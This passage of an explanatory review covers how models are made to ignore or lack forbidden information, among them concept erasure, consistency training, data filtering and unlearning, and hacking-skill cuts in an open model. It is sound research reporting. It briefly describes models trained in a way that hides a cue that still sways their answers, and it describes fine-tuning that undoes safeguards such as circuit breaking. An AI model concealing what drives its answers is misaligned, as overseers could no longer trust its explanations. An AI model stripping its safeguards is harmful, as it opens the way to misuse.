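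Secrecy instructions did have some effect. Without one, readers matched the stories of four of the five models tested this way at least 97 percent of the time. The milder instruction lowered this rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of those models, and by much more for the fourth, GPT-5.4. The rate for Opus was 78 percent with or without the instruction.

Short jokes gave readers no clues to the secret word. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Without a secret, it told the same joke about a library all 15 times. So having a secret seems to have changed what Opus wrote, even though the atom joke didn't reveal which secret it had.

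Single words and short stories are very different from business documents, and even in five-paragraph essays, only Llama's choice of topic revealed the word. Still, the experiment shows why searching a model's output for forbidden words can't establish that the model ignored them.

### Would newer or specially trained models do better?

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B were old models by late 2026, so Christian and Mazor's results may exaggerate the problem in current ones. There is some evidence of progress. AISI found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 notably less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, and Opus 5 avoided the refusals that Arnold and colleagues found in other models.

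Newer models may be worse at ignoring what they know about past events. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models economic data from particular months and asked for market predictions, with and without the date. Jia tested whether adding the date made predictions more pessimistic, and did so more for crisis months, such as September 2008, than for calm ones. This happened in all six models from 2026, four of five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect.

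Jia did not tell the models to ignore later events, so this does not show that newer models are worse at following such an instruction. But it does suggest a problem with the instruction, which has to name a date. If a model is told to use only what people knew in September 2008, the date itself may lead it to include the later crash in its forecast.

Editing activations can make such instructions work better. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, found patterns in two models' activations associated with reasoning from the right point in time. They strengthened these patterns while the models predicted which companies a firm would try to buy, or what would drive a drug company's growth. The models used less information from after the stated date and kept at least 90 percent of their scores on two tests of general ability.

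Weakening the patterns associated with using later knowledge had no such effect. The edits also did not reliably change answers to the multiple-choice questions from prediction markets that the researchers had used to find the patterns. Some edits scored well partly because they confused the model about which period it was in. Merchant and Levy do not consider the method a complete solution and recommend combining it with others.

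Training could also help a model predict what it would have answered without the information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to explain what would change their behavior, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behavior. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

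Consistency training doesn't require a model to predict how it would have answered without the forbidden information. Developers record the model's answer to a question, add a misleading cue such as "I like answer A", and train the model to still give its original answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that this made several Google models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The recorded answer gives the model a specific target to match, which an instruction to ignore the cue cannot provide.

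A model trained to match the whole blind response also learns not to mention the cue, even when the cue still affects its answer, because the blind response never mentions it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the model only for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. In two open models, this reduced bias at least as much as matching the whole response did, and the models largely continued to mention the cue.

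Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four such methods on two small models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure because a good adviser would accept a correct hint. It would be a success when the aim is for the model to ignore information completely, such as race or an author's name.

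Their other main finding is that most of the methods became much less effective when the cue came after the answer options instead of before the question, where it had always been during training. This is a problem for either purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, one method removed 82 percent of the harmful influence of cues placed before the options but only 17 percent for cues placed after them, although the untrained model had followed both about equally. Rate matching lost much less of its effectiveness in that model. An employer who trains a model to ignore a name at the top of a résumé should therefore also test it with the name in a reference at the bottom.

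## Does information suppressed inside a model stay suppressed?

Consistency training works on a model's answers, and it can lose much of its effect when a cue moves to another part of the prompt. Adversarial training and concept erasure instead change the internal numbers from which the model computes its answers. If no method can recover race from those numbers, it shouldn't matter where in the input the cue appeared. But this is hard to verify, because a classifier that fails to find race may just be a poor classifier.

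### An adversary that scores no better than chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave an early warning that suppressed information may not stay suppressed. They trained small networks to predict either whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. For race, they used tweets that the dataset's creators had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. Each group supplied half the tweets, so guessing a tweet's group would be right 50 percent of the time.

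The researchers trained the sentiment network against an adversary that tried to predict race from the network's internal representation. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50 percent and stayed there, which suggested that the training had worked. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0 percent. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. It identified race correctly 56.0 percent of the time. When they repeated this with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7 percent.

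The same thing happened with the other task and with gender and age:

| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, no adversary | Attribute recovered, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

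In every row, the adversary itself had ended up at about 50 percent.

An adversary's score measures only how well that adversary can read the network at that point in training. Suppose a network stores a person's group as +1 or −1, and the adversary learns that +1 means the first group. The network can defeat it by swapping the signs, then swap them again once the adversary learns the new code. The adversary may be right only half the time over the whole of training, even though the group was easy to read at every step. A classifier trained after the network has stopped changing will get every case right. Real networks are unlikely to behave this neatly, but the later classifier always has the advantage of learning from a fixed network.

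Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover the attributes even from the tweets the networks were trained on, with accuracies of 58.1 to 64.3 percent, so the networks had not just memorized how to clean those tweets. Rare words seemed to be part of the explanation. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently got the writer's race right contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers were split, and a network has few chances during training to learn to hide what a rare word reveals.

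Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8 percent, but using two raised it to 57.4 percent. With ten, the network could not learn its task. In a skewed sample, where sentiment and dialect were correlated, larger adversaries raised recovery from 60.6 percent to as much as 69.4 percent.

### Equal averages, separated by a circle

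Linear erasure avoids this contest. LEACE gives the groups the same average representation, which limits how well any linear classifier can tell them apart. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x and y. Four women are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four men are at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But the circle

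x² + y² = 4

has every woman inside it and every man outside. The best straight line gets only six of the eight right. (Even that beats guessing, because LEACE's theorem limits a linear classifier's loss and not the number of cases it gets right.)

One could add a third number, z = x² + y², which is 1 for every woman and 9 for every man. The average z differs between women and men, so a linear method can find and remove z. But x and y remain unchanged, so anyone can recalculate z from them. Kernel methods, which replace z with a large family of curved functions, can fail in the same way if they only perform linear erasure on those functions.

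### What nonlinear protection costs

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier kernel methods. Its method, Obliviator, trains a small network to transform the representation until it is statistically independent of the attribute.

To measure dependence, they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It considers pairs of smooth functions, one of the representation and one of the attribute, and adds up the squares of their covariances:

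HSIC = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

Each σ is the covariance of one pair of functions, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. If the family of functions is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator lowers the HSIC between the representation and the attribute while trying to keep it high between the representation and the information the task needs. After each round, it re-expresses the result using functions that are uncorrelated with the attribute, which makes the useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

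If HSIC were exactly zero for the whole population, no classifier could use the representation to beat a guess based on the groups' sizes. But Obliviator minimizes an estimate from a limited sample, and its search may not find the best solution. Akbari and colleagues say that finding a formula with a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. The protection therefore has to be tested. They attacked each representation with ten classifiers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reported the most successful result. On three datasets, Obliviator brought even that result close to chance, while the best earlier method stopped 8 to 14 points above chance.

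The researchers also got a result much like Elazar and Goldberg's. With a simpler version of their method, the neural networks scored no better than chance, while one of the support vector machines was right about 80 percent of the time. After the researchers compressed the representation into fewer numbers, the neural networks did about as well as that support vector machine. The information had been there throughout in a form that those networks had trouble learning.

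How much task accuracy this protection costs depends heavily on the data. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from representations of tweets until classifiers could identify it only 55 percent of the time. They varied how closely dialect went with sentiment:

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sad tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy, before → after |
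|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75.4% → 74.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 75.6% → 69.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 74.2% → 62.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 72.4% → 57.8% |

Erasure reduced the accuracy of sentiment predictions by less than one point in the balanced sample and by 14.6 points in the most skewed sample, where accuracy fell to not far above chance.

Akbari and colleagues' explanation is that the skewed sample gives a misleading estimate of dependence. Another, simpler explanation is that hiding dialect in the most skewed sample also hides some of the sentiment. In that sample, a classifier that is right about sentiment 72 percent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over both dialects, also identifies dialect correctly 63 percent of the time.

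Fitting the eraser to a balanced sample avoids most of this drawback but gives less protection. The eraser then removes from the representation only the information about dialect that goes beyond what sentiment provides. If dialect and sentiment are correlated among the system's users, correct sentiment predictions will still give some information about dialect.

The amount of useful information lost also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from short biographies, a newer 7-billion-parameter model's representations kept more information about people's professions than BERT's did. When the erasure method had access to the professions, the newer model lost little accuracy. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from how a model mixes information together, and later models may do this less.

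### Erasure without attribute labels

Obliviator requires each person's group label in the data used for erasure, and many companies do not collect that information. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced these labels with what people write about themselves. They used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had models predict whether readers had given an answer a high score. Their method, H-SAL, finds the directions in a model's representation of the question and answer that vary most closely with the author's profile text, and removes 50 of them.

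Erasure using profiles, as in H-SAL, sometimes worked better than erasure using labels. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, the models' accuracy on helpful and unhelpful answers differed by 11.5 points depending on the author's country. Erasure using country labels reduced the gap to 3.4 points, and H-SAL reduced it to 2.0. A profile may reveal an employer, a native language and a city, so it can help identify more of the relevant directions than a country label does. But in a case where the gender gap was only 0.3 points, H-SAL raised it to 1.5.

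H-SAL has the weakest guarantee of the recent methods. It removes the representation's strongest linear relationships with the profile text, and whether that also removes gender or country depends on how much information about them the profile and the answer share. Shao and colleagues give an example where this reasoning fails. Suppose the attribute and the profile can each be 0 or 1, and the representation is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The representation may then have no covariance with either one, so H-SAL would find nothing to remove. But someone who knows the profile can combine it with the representation to work out the attribute exactly. H-SAL therefore doesn't guarantee that any class of predictors will fail, and the study measured gaps between groups rather than whether a new classifier could still recover the attributes.

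H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points, averaged over three language models. The largest drop, from 61.0 to 57.1 percent, removed more than a third of the models' advantage over guessing, which would score 50 percent because half the answers counted as helpful.

### Matching chosen statistics

In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) return to using labels and try to avoid depending on any particular adversary. KINDER passes the representation through as many as 1,024 randomly chosen cosine functions, which play the role that x² + y² played in the circle example. It computes each group's average for these new features and removes the directions in which the averages differ. Higher-order versions also match other statistics, such as how the features vary together within each group.

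With unlimited data and every differing direction removed, the groups match exactly on the chosen statistics. Once their averages match, LEACE's theorem applies, so no linear classifier on the cleaned features can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier may still do better. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only under the further assumption that the chosen statistics determine each group's entire distribution.

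Their measurements suggest that this assumption failed in at least one of their tests. On a set of tweets, 97.5 percent of the original HSIC remained after KINDER removed the differences in averages. Matching second-order statistics left 68.7 percent, and adding third-order statistics left 43.3 percent. Obliviator is designed to reduce HSIC to zero, but Mogharabin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

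KINDER did little harm to accuracy, partly because the researchers chose its settings for task performance rather than for how much information KINDER erased. Accuracy rose from 80.1 to 82.1 percent on biographies and fell from 80.1 to 79.2 percent on tweets. In one test on diagnosing glaucoma from eye scans and clinical notes, it fell from 73.6 to 71.6 percent.

The fairness gains were less stable. In a single run of a model predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, KINDER reduced a combined measure of racial disparity from 23.2 to 15.4. Averaged over three runs, the measure rose from 20.6 to 22.1, but the runs varied so much that the difference means little.

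### Moving to a new hospital

All three teams tested their methods on held-out data from the same sources as their training data, although Shao and colleagues made sure that no user appeared in both sets. A developer also needs to know what happens when the patients, the equipment or the users change.

Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in their chest X-ray study. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, some of them designed to stop models from relying on demographic information. They then tested the models on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease.

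The corrections worked in Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and some of the corrected models closed it with similar overall performance. To test whether such improvements carried over, the researchers compared each model's fairness in Boston with its fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. For the combination of fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was almost perfect, at 0.98. In five combinations it was negative, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak.

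One of their examples shows that a model can become less fair without relying more on the attribute. An ordinary model trained on the California images wrongly declared sick men and sick women healthy at nearly the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about three points. The change of hospital made the images harder to classify, especially those of women, so erasing sex from the model's representation would not necessarily have prevented the gap.

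Partial suppression still helped. Of the six training methods, a form of adversarial training produced the smallest average gap at the new hospitals, even though Elazar and Goldberg had shown that such training can leave much of the information in place. Yang and colleagues also found that a developer with only Boston data would do better, on average, by choosing the model from which a linear classifier could extract the least information about patients, rather than the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The chosen models may still have contained information that a nonlinear classifier could extract.

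Hospitals often have little evidence of this kind. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, calls external testing at several sites "the exception rather than the rule". *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, another review, notes that most studies report only overall performance, which can hide a model's failures on one group.

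Suppression in language models can fail after much smaller changes, such as moving the cue, as in the consistency-training experiments, or changing the prompt format, which weakened an earlier edit meant to suppress information about race.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Defenders of learned suppression can reply that all this attention to recovery misses the point. An employer wants race not to change the decision, and a model can contain information about race without using it. Suppose a model stores an applicant's years of experience and sex, and its last step computes

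score = 10 × years + 0 × sex.

A classifier could identify the applicant's sex perfectly from the stored numbers, but changing the applicant's sex would never change the score. Elazar and Goldberg inferred that models probably rely on demographic information because it is present, but this example shows that a model can store information without using it.

Yang and colleagues accept the distinction, but their results make recoverable information a reasonable warning sign. In the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute for which they report a correlation, models from which the attribute was easier to recover also had larger gaps between groups (0.59 to 0.82). This does not prove that the models used the information, because something in the training could have caused both.

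Unused information can also become harmful if the last step changes. If a developer retrains that step on biased decisions, the 0 in the formula could become −5. Similarly, when researchers refitted a classifier to the biographies edited with LEACE, much of the gender disparity came back. Whether the information can be recovered therefore matters more to a company that will reuse a representation for other tasks than to one that will deploy a finished model unchanged.

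Failing to recover an attribute doesn't prove that it has no influence, either. A model that favors women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs could pass only a bonus or a penalty to its last step. If each combination of sex and job has the same number of applicants, no one can infer an applicant's sex from the bonus or penalty alone, even though sex helped determine it.

To test whether an attribute influences a decision, researchers change the attribute and see whether the decision changes. A swap test does this for résumés, and Karvonen and Marks used one to judge their edit. Nobody knows how to change only the race in an X-ray, so researchers have to intervene inside the model. They can remove the directions associated with race and see whether the diagnoses change.

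That test needs a control, because removing anything from a representation may change the results. Shao and colleagues therefore also removed 50 random directions for comparison. On Stack Exchange's mathematics site, the gap between authors with high and low reputations was 11.8 points. Removing random directions reduced it to 11.1, while removing the directions H-SAL identified reduced it to 1.7, so the models had evidently been using some information in those directions. On Super User, a site about computers, the gender gap fell from 11.6 to 10.7 with random directions and to 10.4 with the H-SAL directions, so most of the improvement could have come from removing anything at all. The mathematics result does not show that the models used reputation itself, since a profile also reveals expertise and writing style.

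Testing whether erased information can be recovered requires new classifiers, trained after the erasure and tested on data that the eraser never received. Testers should use several kinds, since the neural networks used to attack the simpler version of Obliviator failed to recover information that a support vector machine recovered. Developers need to repeat both tests whenever they retrain part of the model. A hospital about to install a diagnostic model should also measure the model's error rates for each group among its own patients, because a model can pass both tests and still miss more disease in women than in men.

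## Keeping knowledge out of training data or suppressing it afterwards

Some forbidden information reaches a model through its inputs, such as an applicant's race in a prompt or a patient's sex in an X-ray. Other forbidden information enters during training. A model trained on much of the web may learn how to make a virus more dangerous or how to break into a computer network, and its developer may want it to know neither. It may also learn which companies went bankrupt in 2020, which an economist needs it not to know when testing whether it could have forecast those bankruptcies from the news of 2019.

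A developer can filter unwanted material out of the training data, so the model never reads it. Another method, called unlearning, is to train the model on everything and suppress the unwanted knowledge afterwards. A filter has to be right before an expensive training run begins, because the developer may discover a mistake only at the end and have to start again. Unlearning is cheaper to revise, but it has to change knowledge already stored across billions of weights.

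Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, block answers and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who download a model can switch off such outside safeguards and retrain the model as they like, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards for open-weight models therefore have to survive changes to the weights.

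### A filter for biology papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could provide such a safeguard. They chose biological knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to build a weapon, and tried to keep it out of language models with 6.9 billion weights.

Their filter has two stages. The first uses a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Software keeps any training document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92 percent of the collection. In the second stage, a small classifier sorts the remaining documents into unwanted material and ordinary biology. Since most documents never reach the classifier, it used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

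The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one dropped every document that the keywords flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The other did the same for most of pretraining but used the classifier to check flagged documents in the final phase, when developers feed the model a larger share of specialized text. The keywords flagged 9.36 percent of the documents in that phase, and the classifier removed only 4.96 percent, clearing nearly half of those flagged. This suggests that a keyword list alone removes a lot of harmless text.

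The standard test of what the models knew has four options per question, and always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them, and measured the probability it assigned to each.

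The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models with the strongest safeguard applied after training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

### Retraining the filtered models

That safeguard, circuit breaking, is a form of learned suppression. It trains a model so that dangerous text produces internal activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while activations for harmless text stay the same. Its aim resembles that of concept erasure, but it targets a body of knowledge instead of an attribute.

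Both kinds of model appeared to lack the forbidden knowledge when the researchers questioned them, but they responded differently to further training on the forbidden subject. Each training step adjusts a model's weights once, after the model has processed a batch of text measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as the safeguards applied after training could withstand.

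In a milder test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, without trying to restore the forbidden knowledge. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models still knew no more about the forbidden subject than before. General encyclopedia articles teach little specialized virology, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept most of that knowledge. This fits earlier research, quoted in the paper, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability without removing it. A company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

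The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be scarcer. Their benchmark and its datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble, but they did not measure how much effort assembling it would take.

Besides filtering out forbidden material, the researchers tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forbidden papers with errors, then mixed these versions into the last phase of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on the tests.

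### Material supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts if they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which a non-expert could easily answer by reading the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such a document itself.

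Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of misuse than either method alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

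How much this weakness matters depends on who controls the model. Someone who can give a downloaded model the right paper already has the paper, so the model only helps them understand it. With a hosted model, the weakness can be useful, because the company could keep sensitive biology out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and connect the database only for researchers it trusts. Circuit breaking would interfere with that arrangement.

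### Facts and dispositions

Filtering seems to work less well on behavior that does not depend on particular facts. Earlier researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of those filtered models and found that it did not consistently resist retraining better than an unfiltered one.

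One proposed explanation is that a scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents has nothing to reconstruct it from. A model can write an insult after reading almost anything, and it may need examples of abuse to learn what to refuse. This is a hypothesis, but it accounts for both sets of results.

Filtering does not always work even for facts. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, report that it was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and in another on narrow scientific topics. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad filter or from a subject that filtering cannot handle. Casper and colleagues also ask whether a model could build a dangerous capability from documents that a filter correctly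 judged harmless. This is the proxy problem again, except that the model would be reconstructing a missing fact instead of a missing attribute.

### Suppression during pretraining

The comparison so far favors removal, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows that suppression can last much longer if it happens while the model is still learning.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank a collection of educational web pages by medical content, removed the most medical 20 percent of the text, and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. A reversed step changes the weights to make the next word of a document less likely, whereas an ordinary step makes it more likely.

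To measure how well this lasted, Glarou and Jaggi retrained each model on text from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted the tokens it needed before it could predict new PubMed text as well as a model pretrained without any filter. The table gives this number as a multiple of what filtering alone required:

| Model size, in weights | Filtering single words and phrases | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining |
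|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

In the largest model, unlearning after pretraining produced about 1.5 times as much resistance as filtering, and suppression during pretraining produced 20 times as much. Unlearning and suppression used the same number of medical tokens, so the amount of medical text does not explain the difference between them.

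This method combines removal and suppression. The medical documents are missing from the text that the model learns to imitate, but the model still processes some of them in the reversed steps, which make it worse at predicting them. In the smallest model, the researchers also tried reversed steps without filtering. This added some resistance, but the combination added much more for the same loss of general ability. Without the filter, ordinary training keeps teaching the medicine that the reversed steps are meant to suppress.

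Tests before any retraining would have ranked the methods wrongly. In the largest model, unlearning raised the loss on medical questions by 4.69 compared with the unfiltered model, and suppression during pretraining raised it by 4.09. Unlearning therefore seemed slightly more effective, but the unlearned model recovered with about a fourteenth as much retraining as the suppressed one.

A second experiment shows this more clearly. Training software uses a running record of recent adjustments to choose the next one. When ordinary and reversed steps shared one record in a small model, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each had its own. Yet the two models needed almost the same amount of retraining (1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone). Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's performance on biology, which the researchers wanted to keep. A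 developer who picked the method that raised the medical loss most would therefore have chosen the worse one.

### How far the twentyfold figure goes

These multiples represent very little text. After filtering alone, the largest model needed 100,000 tokens of PubMed text to catch up, roughly the length of a novel. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million tokens, or about 20 novels, which is 0.01 percent of the text used in its pretraining. Every method in the study failed within the amount of retraining Glarou and Jaggi tried.

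Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study and held up through 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of medical writing, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and layout of research papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models knew particular facts. Its models were also nearly seven times larger and had been trained on far more text. Because of these differences, it would be a mistake to multiply 305 million by 20.

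Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining to about eight times the amount that had undone suppression. The suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, but it was no longer worse than the model whose training had left out individual medical words and phrases. The researchers suggest combining that finer filter with suppression as a next step, which nobody has yet done in this study's setup.

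The growth from 3 to 20 times is encouraging, but it comes from four small models, each pretrained once, and the researchers used a gentler setting for the reversed steps in the largest. Medicine may also differ from the knowledge that developers most want to exclude. A subject with fewer documents would provide less text for the reversed steps. Classifier errors would also do more harm than they do with filtering. If the classifier mistakes a useful biology article for medicine, filtering only deprives the model of the article, but a reversed step can train the model to get its content wrong.

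### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A commercial release in October 2026 tested removal on a skill that is much harder to separate from useful work. While preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights, the Chinese company Moonshot found that the model's ability to break into software had risen steadily during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

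Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on exploiting known flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the test tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3.

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, and the cuts prevented 9.5 points of that rise, about a sixth. This may understate the effect, because scores have little room to move near 100 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Measured in logits, as in the loan decisions earlier, they prevented about 27 percent of the rise. On either scale, most of the improvement remained after the cuts removed the material that Moonshot had identified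 as its source.

There are two possible reasons. Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of security material. The other is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Moonshot's Kimi website explains, so its weights probably still contained whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. A stricter filter, applied from the start, could address both problems.

The other possible reason, that hacking relies on general programming skills, would be harder to fix. Finding the mistake that makes a program crash is everyday debugging, and it is also the first stage of many attacks. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, planning a long task and trying again after a failure will get better at hacking even if it never reads about hacking. A filter can remove a fact by removing the few documents that state it, but the ability to reason about code isn't contained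 in any small set of documents. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders use much the same skills.

To help separate the two explanations, a developer could train small models from scratch with increasingly strict filters and see whether hacking scores keep falling while coding scores stay level. If both scores fell together, hacking skill would be too general to filter out.

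The cut still served Moonshot's stated purpose, which was limited. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what the best existing models could already do. On Moonshot's test, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without the cuts, but it scored lower with them. However, a model that already solves four fifths of the tasks is missing little hacking knowledge, so the filter provides little protection even if it resists retraining well.

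### Models that stop at a date

Economists test whether a model can predict share prices from the news by giving it old headlines and comparing its predictions with what the market did next. A model trained on text about the 2008 crash may only be recalling the crash, and the forecasting experiments showed that telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent this. Some researchers therefore train models on data that contains nothing about those later events.

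The twelve small *DatedGPT* models have cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and each was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, which does no harm, but it cannot contain information from 2016.

Teaching a model to follow instructions after its initial training can reintroduce knowledge from after its cutoff date, because the example answers are usually written by people or recent models with that knowledge. The researchers instead had a recent model write questions and answers from each year's documents. Software then rejected any answer containing words that were neither in the source document nor on a short list of connecting words, which kept new facts out. A recent model still chose which documents and facts to use, so the selection could reflect slight hindsight.

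To measure how much hindsight helps, the researchers had models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. Each headline got one label from the model whose training data ended the year before the headline appeared, and another from the 2024 model, which could have read about the consequences of some of the events.

| Models | Next-day return, clean | Next-day return, with hindsight | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, with hindsight |
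|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DatedGPT*, 1.3 billion weights | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT, 4 billion weights | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |

The return columns show how much higher the next day's return was, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), when a label was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more favorable. The Sharpe ratio is the average return of a portfolio based on the labels divided by how much that return fluctuates, so higher is better. Measured by next-day return, hindsight added 17 percent to the apparent skill of the *DatedGPT* models and 10 percent to that of PIT, a separate family of date-limited models. The 2024 *DatedGPT* model also did slightly better than the 2013 one on general tests, so some of the increase may come from better data, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

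*DatedGPT* gives a much larger headline figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. It comes from a regression that splits the hindsight label into the clean label and the difference between the two:

return = β₁ × clean + β₂ × (hindsight − clean) + other terms.

The premium is based on β₂. Rearranging the terms shows what β₂ measures:

return = (β₁ − β₂) × clean + β₂ × hindsight + other terms.

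It is the value of the second model's label to someone who already has the first model's label. A second opinion usually has some value, and can be very informative, even if nobody knows the future. Suppose that good and bad news are equally common, and that two analysts without hindsight each judge a headline correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the first analyst calls the news good, the chance that it is good is 80 percent. That chance rises to 94 percent if the second analyst agrees and falls to 50 percent if the second disagrees.

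The premium therefore probably includes the ordinary benefit of asking two models. It is also larger for PIT, at 40.1 basis points, although PIT gained less from hindsight in the direct comparison. A fair control would be to run the same regression on two clean models, with cutoffs one and two years before each headline, because any premium there could not come from leaked knowledge about the outcome. Until someone does this, the gains of 3 to 5 basis points in the table are the better estimate.

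### What a date limit costs

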